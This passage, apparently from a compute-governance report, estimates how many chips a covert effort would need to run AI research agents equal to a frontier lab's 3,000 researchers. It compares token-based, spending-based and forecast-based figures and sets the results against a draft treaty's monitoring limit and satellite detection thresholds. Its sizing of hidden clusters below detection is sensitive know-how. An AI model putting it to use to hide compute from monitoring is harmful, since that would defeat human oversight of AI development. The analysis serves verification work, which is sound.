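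Epoch AI also calculated a price of $1 to $10 for an hour of a software engineer's work. The $6 figure is within that range, but both are based on METR's tasks, so their agreement adds little evidence. Both also cover only work that models can already do.

### Estimates from the brain

An older method compares chips with the human brain instead of counting tokens. If the brain performs 10^15 operations per second, or about 8.6 × 10^19 a day, OpenAI's 10^25 operations a day would match a little over 100,000 brains. Epoch rounds this to 100,000, which implies about 4.8 H100-equivalents per brain.

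Epoch describes the result as around 500 times smaller than its own estimate, but 7 million divided by 100,000 is only 70. The two estimates differ because a language model does a worker's day of tasks with far less arithmetic than the brain would use according to this figure. Epoch's median worker uses about 1.4 × 10^18 operations a day, a sixtieth of the figure for the brain.

The brain's speed is very uncertain, and the result depends heavily on how one counts the chips. At its listed 8-bit speed, one H100 matches two brains, so a brain would need only half a chip. Epoch's 10^25 operations amount to only about 12% of that speed, which is why a brain seems to need several chips. Even if both speeds were exact, a chip as fast as the brain would not necessarily be as good at research. The brain figure is therefore a poor guide to how many chips an agent needs, although it shows how much older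 estimates could differ from those based on tokens.

### The AI 2027 forecast

*AI 2027* is a scenario of very rapid AI progress that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. Its *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) estimates the hardware the scenario would require. In the forecast for the first quarter of 2027, the leading company has 7 million H100-equivalents and uses 6% of them to run research agents, less than half the share it uses for experiments. These roughly 400,000 H100-equivalents run 300,000 copies at 230 tokens per second each, so one copy needs about 1.3 H100-equivalents.

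The forecast assumes that the company designs its own inference chip, with the arithmetic speed of 100 H100s, the memory bandwidth of 200, and 17.8 terabytes of memory. The company runs its agents on 4,000 of these chips, which are equivalent to 400,000 H100s in arithmetic speed and 800,000 in memory bandwidth. Measured by bandwidth, each copy of the agent needs the equivalent of 2.7 H100s.

Dean's model has 10 trillion parameters, which take up 5 terabytes at four bits each. Each agent has 20,000 tokens of context. Dean fits 440 agents' caches into 11 terabytes, so each cache takes 25 gigabytes. One can reproduce the forecast by spreading a copy of the model over four chips, which together read 2,880 terabytes per second and serve 300 agents:

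data read per step = 5 TB + 300 × 25 GB = 12.5 TB

speed of each agent = 2,880 TB/s ÷ 12.5 TB = 230 tokens per second

The 4,000 chips form 1,000 such groups, which gives the 300,000 copies.

Dean also calculates two extremes for 1,000 chips. In one, every chip holds its own model and as many agents as fit in memory. In the other, ten chips share a model and serve only ten agents. The middle row shows the forecast scaled down to 1,000 chips.

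| Arrangement of 1,000 chips | Copies | Tokens per second for each copy | Tokens per second in total | H100-equivalents per copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model per chip, 440 copies each | 440,000 | 45 | 19.8 million | 0.23 |
| One model per four chips, 300 copies each | 75,000 | 230 | 17.3 million | 1.3 |
| One model per ten chips, 10 copies each | 1,000 | 1,350 | 1.35 million | 100 |

The number of chips per copy varies more than 400-fold, though every row uses the same model and hardware. A count of copies is therefore of little use without the speed at which each copy runs.

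Moving from the first row to the second makes each agent five times as fast and reduces total output by only 13%. Real servers lose much more output for a gain in speed, as the B200 benchmarks showed. Dean did not fully account for communication between chips but considered it unlikely to change the results significantly.

### Checking the forecast's arithmetic

Dean treats memory bandwidth as the most direct measure of inference performance and does not calculate the arithmetic the agents need. With 10 trillion parameters in use, each token takes 20 trillion operations, so a chip that serves 75 copies at 230 tokens per second must perform 3.45 × 10^17 operations per second. This exceeds the chip's 16-bit speed of 10^17. If the chip calculates four times as fast with 4-bit numbers, as the B200 does, its peak is 4 × 10^17 and the agents would use 86% of it.

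That is far above the 5% to 30% that Epoch assumed for OpenAI. At 30%, each copy would get about 80 tokens per second instead of 230. The same check on the rest of Dean's forecast gives a different result, because the model shrinks during 2027 as the company finds more efficient designs.

| Quarter of 2027 | H100-equivalents | Copies | Tokens per second for each copy | Parameters | Share of 4-bit peak speed needed |
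|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 400,000 | 300,000 | 230 | 10 trillion | 86% |
| Second | 600,000 | 400,000 | 290 | 10 trillion | 97% |
| Third | 800,000 | 500,000 | 360 | 5 trillion | 56% |
| Fourth | 1 million | 600,000 | 430 | 2 trillion | 26% |

The forecasts for the first half of the year look unattainable on the stated hardware, but the fourth-quarter forecast is within Epoch's range.

The assumed chip also has unusually high memory bandwidth, at 7.2 terabytes per second per H100-equivalent, compared with 3.2 for Nvidia's GB300. 400,000 H100-equivalents of GB300s could run the same 300,000 copies at only about 100 tokens per second, even before allowing for arithmetic or communication.

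### A longer context

A context of 20,000 tokens is short for a research agent, given the medians of 70,000 to 140,000 tokens in recorded agent use. If Dean's agents each had a context of 200,000 tokens, their caches would grow from 25 to 250 gigabytes.

Three hundred such caches would no longer fit on four chips. If we set aside 1.8 terabytes per chip for other purposes, as Dean does, the four chips have room for 236 agents. They must then read 64 terabytes at every step, which lowers the speed to 45 tokens per second. The whole fleet would have about a fifth fewer copies, 236,000 instead of 300,000, but would write 6.5 times fewer tokens.

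How much a longer context slows generation depends on the design of the cache. Dean's 25 gigabytes works out to 1.25 megabytes per token. Standard attention with Dean's dimensions (250 layers and 50,000 numbers per layer for each key and each value) would need ten times as much at four bits per number, so Dean already assumes substantial compression. Current designs compress further. A 250-layer model using DeepSeek-V3's compressed vectors, stored at one byte per number, would need only 144 kilobytes per token. A context of 200,000 tokens would then take up 29 gigabytes, and the bandwidth would allow 211 tokens per second.

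Dean therefore assumed too little context for today's agents and too much memory per token for today's models. The two errors nearly cancel, so arithmetic is the more serious problem.

### The estimates in one unit

Comparing Dean's copies with the workers in the other estimates requires a conversion. Dean describes 230 tokens per second as about 20 times human thinking speed. A copy running all day at that speed does as much thinking as 60 people working eight hours each, so 300,000 copies would count as 18 million people.

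| Estimate | Number supported | H100-equivalents | H100-equivalents each | What one of them is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 7 million | 480,000 | 0.07 (0.0016 to 1.2) | Eight hours of work that models can do |
| Chan and colleagues | 20 million | 480,000, from Epoch | 0.024 (0.0024 to 0.24) | 500,000 output tokens |
| caseymilkweed | not given | not given | 0.17 | Eight hours of work that models completed |
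| Brain computation | 100,000 | 480,000 | 4.8 | 10^15 operations per second, day and night |
| Dean, by copies | 300,000 | 400,000 | 1.3 | 230 tokens per second, day and night |
| Dean, by thinking speed | 18 million | 400,000 | 0.022 | Eight hours of human thinking |

Chan and colleagues' 0.024 and the 0.022 from Dean's forecast are close only by coincidence. The model in Dean's forecast needs 33 to 200 times as much arithmetic per token as Epoch guesses GPT-5 needs. The forecast offsets most of that difference by assuming 4-bit arithmetic at close to peak speed, while Epoch assumed that most of the arithmetic speed goes unused. Correcting the forecast's utilization to 30% would make the two estimates differ by a factor of about three.

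Epoch's figure is close to Chan and colleagues', but that isn't independent confirmation either, because one estimate uses the other's method and this conversion uses the same chips for both.

Dean's 1.3 H100-equivalents per copy and the upper limit of Epoch's interval, 1.2, cover different amounts of work. Dean's copy writes about 20 million tokens a day, while Epoch's interval describes a worker who stops after eight hours' worth of human work. At 2 million tokens per researcher-day, Dean's copy would do ten researcher-days of work every day.

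Using 2 million tokens for everyone removes the differences in what counts as a worker and leaves the differences in hardware and models.

| Estimate | Tokens per H100-equivalent per day | H100-equivalents per researcher at 2 million tokens a day |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 40 million | 0.05 |
| Chan and colleagues, with Epoch's chips | 21 million | 0.10 |
| Dean's forecast | 15 million | 0.13 |
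| Dean, at 30% of peak arithmetic speed | 5.2 million | 0.39 |
| Dean, with 200,000-token contexts and no better cache | 2.3 million | 0.87 |

The first three rows now differ by less than a factor of three. The eight-H200 server, which runs a much smaller model than Dean's and uses longer contexts, would come to 0.12. None of these figures includes failed attempts, and only the server's figure includes the time to read new input.

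The last two rows cover the possibility that the best research models are very large. Few outsiders know how large they are, so an estimate near 0.1, though reasonable for a model like DeepSeek-V3, could be several times too low for a frontier model.

Some widely quoted figures can't be converted to chip counts. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that the total cognitive labor of AI systems is growing more than 500 times faster than that of humans. This figure compares two growth rates, so it gives neither the size of the AI workforce nor the amount of hardware it runs on. The growth rate for AI also combines additional chips with more efficient and more capable models.

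### How many agents Anthropic runs

All the figures in these tables are calculations of what hardware could support. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* instead gives a figure from actual use, about 30,000 agents running at once in August 2026.

That is a tenth of the 300,000 copies that Dean forecast for early 2027. The gap in output is probably larger. If Anthropic's agents write at 50 tokens per second, a common speed for a standard service, together they produce 1.5 million tokens per second, compared with 69 million in the forecast. The forecast concerns a later date and a company with models that can replace human programmers, so the gap doesn't refute it. At the recent growth rate of token use by OpenAI's researchers, a tenfold rise would take less than four months, though such growth can't continue for long.

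The number of agents also isn't enough to work out how many chips they use. On servers like the one with eight H200s, 30,000 agents writing continuously would need about 3,700 chips, or 5,400 if we include the time they take to read new input. At Dean's 1.3 H100-equivalents per copy, they would need 40,000 H100-equivalents. These numbers are all small for a company of Anthropic's size. Epoch AI puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Dean forecast that a leading company would pay $30 billion a year for 4 million H100-equivalents in 2026. At that price, Anthropic's spending would pay for about 5 million during the quarter, and its agents would use less than 1% of them.

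*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August, the company's interactive agents ran six hours for every hour its employees worked. OpenAI's ratio of 3.1 covers only its research organization, so the two companies' figures are not directly comparable.

The six-to-one ratio fits the count of 30,000 agents if the workforce is 5,000 people and the agents run eight hours a day, or if it is 15,000 people and they run day and night. The workforce could be smaller if the ratio leaves out agents in automated pipelines, as the word "interactive" suggests.

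Counting each agent as one researcher produces another coincidence. A lab with 3,000 researchers, the middle of the assumed range, would have 11 times its human labor if it added 30,000 agents. Cotra estimated that doubling the pace of AI progress takes about ten times as much labor, and METR found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. This match looks like confirmation that a running agent is worth one researcher.

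The match depends on an arbitrary choice. If the agents run day and night, they provide 90,000 agent-workdays every 24 hours, and the lab's total labor would be 31 times its human labor. If an agent-workday is worth only a fifth of a researcher-day, as OpenAI's survey suggested, the multiple falls to 7. Some of the agents may also be doing sales, legal or other non-research work.

People may also be unable to use everything the agents produce. Wilmers and colleagues found that even employees in non-technical jobs would need half their work week to read all their agents' output. They describe human attention as the bottleneck, and employees have built tools to monitor agents instead of reading everything. An operator with few people would reach this limit sooner unless it let agents judge one another's work, in which case the chips running those judges would add to the hardware it needs.

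## How many chips would match a frontier lab's research staff

To match 3,000 researchers, the middle of the working range for a frontier lab, a covert effort would need about 65 chips based on the tokens their work takes, or 6,000 to 30,000 based on what OpenAI's researchers spend on agents. Both estimates grow in proportion to the staff, so matching 1,000 researchers would take a third as many chips and matching 5,000 would take two-thirds more.

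### Starting from tokens

At 2 million output tokens per researcher-day, 3,000 researchers need 6 billion tokens a day. DeepSeek's public service generated 93 million per chip per day. At that rate:

3,000 × 2 million ÷ 93 million = 65 chips

One chip would then do the work of 46 researchers. This is too optimistic for research agents because they have much more input to process. DeepSeek's service received 1.6 new input tokens for each output token, while agents with the developers' token mix receive about 21. Processing that much input for 3,000 researchers would by itself occupy about 110 H200s. Long contexts also slow generation. With 100,000 tokens of context per agent, the example server with eight H200s delivers about 16 million output tokens per chip per day, including the time it spends processing input, which raises the requirement to 375 chips.

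Retrying failed tasks takes more chips. OpenAI's agents finish 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks without help, so if the operator retried every failure and the attempts were independent, a task would take 2.2 attempts on average. That brings the number to 825 chips. The operator also has to recognize which attempts succeeded, which can be hard even in mathematics. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that OpenAI released a set of results from an internal model on October 6, and the next day withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others. If the operator misses such an error, it won't retry the task, and other agents may build on the faulty result.

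The choice of model could matter more than either correction. If the research needs a model that takes ten times as much hardware per token as DeepSeek-V3, the number of chips required rises from 825 to 8,250, which is 127 times the first estimate.

### Starting from spending

In mid-August, OpenAI's median researcher used more than $600 of agent inference a day at API prices. At $600 each, 3,000 researchers would use $1.8 million a day. An H100 rents for about $2.50 an hour, or $60 a day, so $1.8 million a day would rent about 30,000 chips.

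This estimate is an upper limit because it assumes that the whole API price pays for chips. The Rundown AI notes that OpenAI doesn't disclose what it spends to run the agents. Epoch AI's *Can AI companies become profitable* estimates that from August to December 2025, OpenAI took in $6 billion and spent $4 billion, or two-thirds of that revenue, on inference compute. The share is probably lower for paid API use, since OpenAI also had to serve ChatGPT users who pay nothing. For Anthropic, Epoch AI considers gross margins of 40% to 80%, which would mean that serving costs 20% to 60% of revenue. If serving costs a fifth of the API price, $1.8 million of use needs 6,000 chips.

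The estimate of 6,000 to 30,000 chips uses August figures. The Rundown AI reports a median of $2,400 a day for October, which would raise the estimate to between 24,000 and 120,000 chips. But a researcher's job did not grow fourfold in two months, so the August figure is a better starting point for an operator that has to economize.

Even for August, $600 is a poor measure of what a researcher's labor costs because it is a median, and the published figures imply a mean of at least $940. If use follows a lognormal distribution, which is common when a few people account for much of the total, a median of $600 and a 90th percentile of $7,000 imply a mean of about $3,800. Using that mean instead of the median would multiply the number of chips by about six.

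The rental price is uncertain too. Epoch AI cites long-term contracts from August 2025 at $1.30 to $1.60 per H100-equivalent per hour. Its *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the 2026 price rise at about 30%, which would raise those rates to between $41 and $50 a day. At $45 a day, the same spending would pay for a third more chips than at $60.

Finally, these agents assist researchers rather than replace them. OpenAI's survey suggests that each person's agents add the equivalent of about two-thirds of a researcher, so adding the equivalent of one researcher takes 1.5 times the spending per person. With that correction and the minimum mean of $940, the August range becomes 14,000 to 70,000 chips.

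### Why the two estimates differ

The gap comes from the cost per token, and the number of output tokens explains none of it. On the earlier assumptions about prices and token mix, $600 buys about 1.7 million output tokens, slightly fewer than the 2 million in the first estimate. Renting 65 chips at $60 a day costs about $1.30 per researcher, and $600 is about 465 times as much.

| Difference between the two estimates | Factor |
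|---|---|
| 1.7 million output tokens instead of 2 million | 0.85 |
| Contexts of 100,000 tokens and more reading | 5.8 |
| API price relative to the cost of the chips | 5, or 1 if they are equal |
| Costlier model and less efficient serving | 19, or 94 if price equals cost |
| All four multiplied together | about 465 |

Retries are absent from the table because OpenAI's bill already includes its agents' failed attempts.

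The factor for contexts comes from comparing the example server with DeepSeek's service. The factor for model and serving is what remains after dividing by the other factors, so it includes any error in the assumed prices. If the model costs ten times as much as DeepSeek-V3 and the API price is five times the cost, a factor of about two remains. Faster agents could account for this remaining factor because they take more chip time per token, and spare capacity for busy hours would add to it.

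A factor of 94 is much harder to explain. Epoch AI guesses that GPT-5 has 1.4 to 8 times as many active parameters as DeepSeek-V3. OpenAI's newer models may be larger, but they seem unlikely to cost dozens of times as much to run as DeepSeek-V3. The cost of producing the tokens is therefore probably closer to a fifth of the API price than to the full price, so August's median spending more plausibly corresponds to 6,000 chips than to 30,000.

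### Low, central and high cases

The three cases below start from the example server and apply the same formula:

chips = researchers × tokens per researcher-day × attempts × relative hardware ÷ (tokens per chip per day × share of the day)

| Input | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers to match | 3,000 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Output tokens per researcher-day | 500,000 | 2 million | 8 million |
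| Attempts per success | 1 | 2.2 | 2.9 |
| Output tokens per chip per day with DeepSeek-V3 | 16 million | 16 million | 16 million |
| Hardware per token relative to DeepSeek-V3 | 1 | 3 | 10 |
| Share of the day the chips have a full load | 100% | 80% | 80% |
| **Chips (H200s)** | **94** | **3,100** | **54,000** |
| Researchers per chip | 32 | 1 | 0.06 |

The token counts are the bottom, middle and top of the working range. The central and high cases use OpenAI's unassisted success rates of 46% for two-to-four-hour tasks and 35% for four-to-eight-hour tasks. On a logarithmic scale, the midpoint of Epoch AI's guess for GPT-5 is about 120 billion active parameters, roughly three times DeepSeek-V3's 37 billion. The 80% load is similar to that of DeepSeek's service.

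The low case would take a lot of luck, because it assumes that agents write only as much as they did in RE-Bench runs of up to eight hours, that this output replaces a full day of a researcher's work, and that every attempt succeeds. The high case combines a very large model with long reasoning and frequent failure, and falls within the corrected August range of 14,000 to 70,000 chips.

The central case is below that range, partly because it assumes fewer tokens per researcher than OpenAI uses. It may also underestimate how much compute it takes to run a frontier model.

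Agents' running time provides another check, which needs neither API prices nor a count of tokens per researcher-day. In October, each OpenAI researcher used an average of 5.7 agent-workdays a day, according to The Rundown AI. If those agents add two-thirds of a researcher, an agent-workday is worth about 12% of a researcher-day, down from about a fifth in August, when the average was 3.1. Matching 3,000 researchers would then take 25,650 agent-workdays a day, or 8,550 copies running around the clock. On servers like the example, those copies would need about 1,500 chips with DeepSeek-V3 and 4,600 with a model three times as costly to run.

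That is 1.5 times the central case, which is close agreement for estimates this rough. Only 101 people answered the survey behind this estimate, so the agreement may be partly luck. The calculation also assumes every running copy is always reading or writing. Copies that spend some of their time waiting for programs to finish would need fewer chips.

### Servers, megawatts and share of a lab's fleet

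Epoch AI estimates that an H100 or H200 draws 1,453 watts, including its share of the server and other computing equipment. Scher and colleagues put the purchase price of 16 H100s at roughly $500,000.

| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servers with eight chips | 12 | 387 | 6,800 |
| Power for computing equipment | 0.14 MW | 4.5 MW | 79 MW |
| Cost of the chips at 2025 H100 prices | $3 million | $97 million | $1.7 billion |
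| Share of OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025 | 0.005% | 0.2% | 3% |
| Share of a fleet of 5 million H100-equivalents | 0.002% | 0.06% | 1% |

Epoch AI multiplies the power by 1.1 to 1.7 to account for cooling and other losses, so the central case would draw 5 to 8 megawatts in total.

OpenAI had about 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million. Epoch AI's median estimates for the same date are 1.58 million for Google DeepMind, 1.19 million for Anthropic and 1 million for Meta's AI lab. The central case is 0.2% to 0.3% of each lab's total.

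Those fleets have grown since. Epoch AI cites forecasts that OpenAI and Anthropic will each have 5 to 6 gigawatts by the end of 2026. OpenAI's mix of Nvidia chips a year earlier provided about 945 H100-equivalents per megawatt. At that ratio, each lab would have 4.7 to 5.7 million. Newer chips would raise the number because they do more arithmetic per watt. Even in the high case, matching the research staff would therefore take only about 1% of the hardware a leading lab probably has now.

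A lab's research staff also use far more hardware than their agents do. At the end of 2025, OpenAI used about half of its fleet, or 900,000 H100-equivalents, for research and development. That figure includes chips for experiments and training, which these three cases leave out.

All three cases exceed the limit in the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, which would allow up to 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities. The low case needs about six times that many, and the central case needs more than 190 times as many.

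The central case would take up much less space on newer hardware. In arithmetic speed, 3,100 H100-equivalents equal 17 of Nvidia's GB300 racks. But in the DeepSeek R1 benchmarks, one rack did the work of about 850 H100s, or roughly 570 H200s. If that held for research agents, six racks, together drawing about 1 megawatt, would be enough. Six is a rough estimate because the benchmarks used much shorter requests than agents send. In November, Epoch AI introduced an index that compares chips by memory and communication as well as arithmetic speed, which should make such conversions more reliable.

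### What the effort must already have

The cluster also needs the weights of a capable model. At one byte per parameter, a model three times the size of DeepSeek-V3 would take up about 2 terabytes, most of the memory of two eight-chip servers. Anyone can download an open-weight model, but the success rates in the central and high cases come from OpenAI's own models. If the best model the effort could get succeeded half as often, the central case would double to about 6,200 chips.

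Even with OpenAI's weights, a covert effort would not have the equivalent of 3,000 independent researchers today. In September, OpenAI described its system as an automated research intern that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction. It hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Researchers the company interviewed for its November report still criticized agents' judgment. They credited people with the ideas they discussed behind GPT-6 Astra, but said Codex had helped produce key insights for training GPT-6.2 Astra. With current models, a covert effort would therefore also need people to choose research directions and judge results, and nobody has established how many. The hardware in the three cases is closer to what is needed for the work a staff of 3,000 could delegate than for everything the staff does.

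The effort also needs engineers who can serve the model efficiently, because all three cases assume a well-tuned server. Without speculative decoding, for example, the central case would grow to about 7,900 chips. Open-source software reduces the expertise required, but engineers still have to adapt it to their own model and chips. OpenAI's agents usually needed help with this kind of work, so an effort without experienced engineers couldn't count on its agents to build the serving system.

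## Which assumptions move the answer most

The high case needs more than 570 times as many chips as the low case, but the two cases differ in four inputs, so comparing them doesn't show which inputs matter most.

### Combining uncertain factors

The number of chips is a product, so a given percentage error has the same effect in any factor. If the estimate of tokens is 50% too high, the answer is 50% too high, and the same is true for the compute the model uses per token. But some factors could be much further off than others, so the answer's uncertainty comes mainly from the least certain factor.

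Suppose each factor is lognormal, meaning that its logarithm follows a bell curve. A 90% range of ×/÷10 then means a 90% chance that the true value lies between a tenth of the central estimate and ten times that estimate. If the factors are independent, their ranges F₁, F₂ and so on combine as:

log F = √((log F₁)² + (log F₂)² + …)

This estimate uses ranges of ×/÷10 for tokens per researcher-day, ×/÷5 for the hardware a model needs per token, ×/÷3 for serving efficiency and ×/÷3 for labor quality (how much of a researcher's work the agents' output replaces). The squared base-10 logarithms are 1, 0.49, 0.23 and 0.23. Their sum is 1.94, whose square root is 1.39, so the number of chips is uncertain by about ×/÷25. Multiplying the four ranges would give ×/÷450, but the number of chips would be off by that much only if all four errors were extreme and in the same direction.

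Uncertainty about tokens accounts for about half the variance (1 of the 1.94). Knowing the tokens exactly would shrink the range to ×/÷9, while knowing the serving efficiency exactly would shrink it only to ×/÷20.

Epoch AI's published estimate has a similar pattern. Its interval of 400,000 to 300 million digital workers is ×/÷27, while its ranges for arithmetic per token and utilization are each about ×/÷2.4. If those two ranges are 90% ranges, together they explain only about 15% of the variance in the estimate. Most of the rest must come from converting tokens into workers.

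### Better ranges for the four factors

The evidence on tokens supports a narrower range than a factor of 10 either way. The working range, 500,000 to 8 million, is a factor of 4 either side of 2 million. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, found that runs on the same coding task can differ 30-fold in tokens, although the largest of four runs typically used about twice as many as the smallest. These differences average out over the thousands of tasks a large fleet runs each day, but differences between models do not. On the same tasks, Kimi-K2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 used an average of over 1.5 million more tokens than GPT-5.

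An uncertainty range of ×/÷5 still seems right for the model's compute per token. Quilici and colleagues describe Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, as similar in size to Anthropic's Fable 5. That is about four times DeepSeek-V3's size, close to the central case's assumption that the model needs three times as much compute per token as DeepSeek-V3. But an operator might choose a model that needs much less. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) estimates that chips produced over the next two years could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents on today's most capable models, or billions on models that need less compute.

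A range of ×/÷3 for serving efficiency is reasonable if the type of chip is known, but too narrow for an inspector who knows only the number of H100-equivalents. For example, the GB200 and GB300 have about the same 8-bit speed, but the GB300 has more memory. SemiAnalysis' *GB300 NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72 Inference Performance & Perf per Dollar* reports up to 2.83 times as much throughput from the GB300 on DeepSeek V4 Pro.

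For labor quality, a range of ×/÷5 is more realistic than ×/÷3. OpenAI's survey implied that agents add the work of two-thirds of a researcher per person. Anthropic's staff said AI had sped up their work about 12-fold, which would mean that it adds the work of 11 researchers per person. These estimates differ by a factor of about 16, or ×/÷4 around their geometric midpoint, and the true value could lie outside them.

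| Factor | Starting range | Share of variance | Revised range | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per researcher-day | ×/÷10 | 51% | ×/÷4 | 23% |
| Model's hardware per token | ×/÷5 | 25% | ×/÷5 | 31% |
| Serving efficiency | ×/÷3 | 12% | ×/÷3 | 15% |
| Labor quality | ×/÷3 | 12% | ×/÷5 | 31% |
| **Number of chips** | **×/÷25** | | **×/÷18** | |

The total range narrows only a little, but tokens no longer dominate it. Dividing and multiplying the central case of 3,100 chips by 18 gives a range of about 170 to 55,000. On these assumptions, there is about a one-in-four chance that matching 3,000 researchers takes fewer than 1,000 chips, and about a three-in-four chance that it takes fewer than 10,000, which is roughly the size at which satellites reliably detect a site.

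### When the factors move together

The calculation assumes that the factors are independent, but a stronger model may use more compute per token and need fewer tokens. If two factors have correlation ρ, the sum under the square root gains the term 2ρ × log F₁ × log F₂. A correlation of −0.5 between the number of tokens and the compute per token would narrow the revised range from ×/÷18 to ×/÷12.

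Another correlation, of +0.5 between tokens and the extra labor needed to make up for poor quality, would widen the range to ×/÷26. A model that fails often needs more attempts and may also use more tokens on each. Bai and colleagues compared 230 coding problems that all eight of their models solved with 100 that all eight failed. The models generally used more tokens on the problems they failed, with an increase of less than 500,000 for GPT-5 but about 2 million for Kimi-K2. If this correlation and the earlier one both held, they would cancel and leave the range at ×/÷18.

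An operator can weaken the second correlation by stopping attempts that run too long. Bai and colleagues ran agents repeatedly on the same problems and found that accuracy rose modestly from the cheapest run to the next cheapest, then leveled off. In the expensive runs, agents repeatedly viewed and edited the same files much more often.

### Floors and thresholds

For small efforts, the lognormal model can produce impossibly low estimates. Matching 100 researchers would take about 100 chips in the central case, with a range of 6 to 1,850. But a model three times the size of DeepSeek-V3 needs about 15 H200s just to hold its weights, even if it serves only one agent.

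The floor depends on memory, so the same limit in H100-equivalents can rule out a model on one type of chip and allow it on another. Kimi K3 doesn't fit on a single server with eight B200s, according to Quilici and colleagues. At four bits per parameter, its weights take up 1.4 terabytes and need 18 H100s, two more than the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would allow outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H200s count the same as 16 H100s under that limit, but they could hold the weights and have room for about 300 agents with 100,000 tokens of context each. The floor makes no difference for an effort with thousands of chips.

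Agents that can't finish a task don't replace one that can, no matter how many of them run. Epoch AI notes that people can do many tasks that AI systems can't do with any amount of inference compute. If a tenth of a lab's research is beyond the agents, matching 3,000 researchers takes the work of 300 people as well as the chips.

The lognormal model leaves out the possibility that no number of chips is enough. If there is a 40% chance that the available agents can't do some indispensable part of the research, the chance that an effort could match the lab with fewer than 10,000 chips falls from 75% to 45%. The agents' ability could therefore matter more than any of the four factors in the table.

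Diminishing returns make labor quality more important too. When λ is below 1, making up for less valuable work takes disproportionately many copies, so the uncertainty about quality is raised to the power 1/λ. A range of ×/÷5 becomes ×/÷7.5 at λ = 0.8 and ×/÷25 at λ = 0.5. The range for the number of chips widens to ×/÷23 at λ = 0.8 and ×/÷55 at λ = 0.5, where labor quality accounts for 64% of the variance. Naam, in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (2026), is skeptical that large numbers of agents working in parallel would dramatically increase what AI can do.

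### Three tests of the central case

| Change | Effect on chips | Chips needed instead of 3,100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million tokens of context instead of 100,000 | ×4 | 12,000 |
| Agents ten times as fast | ×6 to ×30 | 19,000 to 91,000 |
| One year of efficiency gains | ÷4 to ÷13 | 240 to 720 |

**Longer context.** With a million tokens per agent, the example server with eight H200s has room for 6 agents instead of 65. Writing a researcher-day of output takes 79 minutes instead of 15. Processing new input still takes 7 minutes, so the total rises from 22 minutes to 86.

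These totals leave out attention, the work of comparing each new token with earlier ones. DeepSeek-V3 compares each new token with all earlier ones, which would add about 45 minutes at a context of 100,000 tokens and more than seven hours at a million. Even without a longer context, including this work would roughly triple the central case, to about 9,000 chips. Newer models with sparse attention avoid most of it.

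The cache design matters more than the context length. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the same server fits 645 agents with a million tokens of context each. At 29 milliseconds per step, they would together write about 22,000 tokens per second, ten times what DeepSeek-V3 delivers with 100,000 tokens per agent.

A million tokens is also far above typical use. In the agent requests that Quilici and colleagues replayed on DeepSeek V4 Pro, the median input was 88,000 tokens and the 99th percentile was 675,000. Programs also keep contexts short when they hand part of the work to a new agent, which starts with an empty history. Such subagents appear in 44% of the sessions described in SemiAnalysis' *AgentX v1.0 methodology*.

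**Faster agents.** At ten times the example server's speed, each agent would generate about 340 tokens per second. *Ultra-High Interactivity on NVIDIA GPUs?* (Shan, Nishball and Quilici, 2026) describes one configuration in which raising the speed for each user from about 25 to 260 tokens per second cut each chip's throughput from about 5,900 to 200 tokens per second, roughly 30-fold.

The penalty for speed can be much smaller. Morph's *InferenceX, explained* lists results for Kimi K3 on B300 chips with recorded agent traffic. Going from 50 to 200 tokens per second per user reduced throughput from 6,083 to 2,027, so agents four times as fast needed three times as many chips for the same total throughput. If the same trend continued, agents ten times as fast would need about six times as many chips, and faster agents would raise a population's output whenever λ is below about 0.56. With the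 earlier B200 figures, that threshold is 0.32, so whether faster agents are better at λ = 0.5 depends on the server.

A third comparison uses TileRT, specialized software that avoids most of the delays between successive calculations on a chip. In a test by Shan and colleagues, it reached 340 tokens per second on eight B200s with GLM-5, a model slightly larger than DeepSeek-V3, but could serve only one agent at a time. With the central case's tokens, retries and load, the work of 3,000 researchers would take about 4,500 B200s for decode alone, while about 1,000 H200s could do both prefill and decode with DeepSeek-V3 at ordinary speed. The test used inputs of 8,000 tokens, so agents with longer contexts would probably run slower.

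**A year of efficiency gains.** If the whole 13-fold yearly fall in price came from better models and software, the central case would shrink to 240 chips. If newer chips and lower profit margins accounted for a factor of three of that fall, the remaining gain would be about fourfold, and the central case would shrink to 720 chips.

The rate is very uncertain. *The Price of Progress* cites one study in which the cost of a correct answer fell 3.2-fold a year on one mathematics benchmark, which would leave 960 chips, and 24.5-fold on another, which would leave 127. It also cites an earlier Epoch AI estimate of 10- to 1,000-fold, depending on the level of performance. A thousandfold fall would leave three chips, far too few to hold the model.

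Newer hardware also does more agent work per H100-equivalent, so a fixed treaty limit allows more research labor each year. By the figures in Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, each H100-equivalent does 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier. But the lab's own staff also benefit from better agents, so a covert effort that matches this year's staff may fall behind next year's.

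### Which data would narrow the range

Measuring one factor to within ×/÷1.5 would modestly narrow the revised range of ×/÷18. The range would shrink to ×/÷11 if that factor were the model's cost or labor quality, ×/÷13 if it were tokens, and ×/÷15 if it were serving efficiency.

Labs could help more by reporting tokens per completed research task, along with the time each task would take a person. If the count included tokens spent on failed attempts, it would account for both token use and most of labor quality. Knowing that combined figure to within a factor of 1.5 would narrow the estimate to within a factor of 7 of the central case, or about 420 to 23,000 chips.

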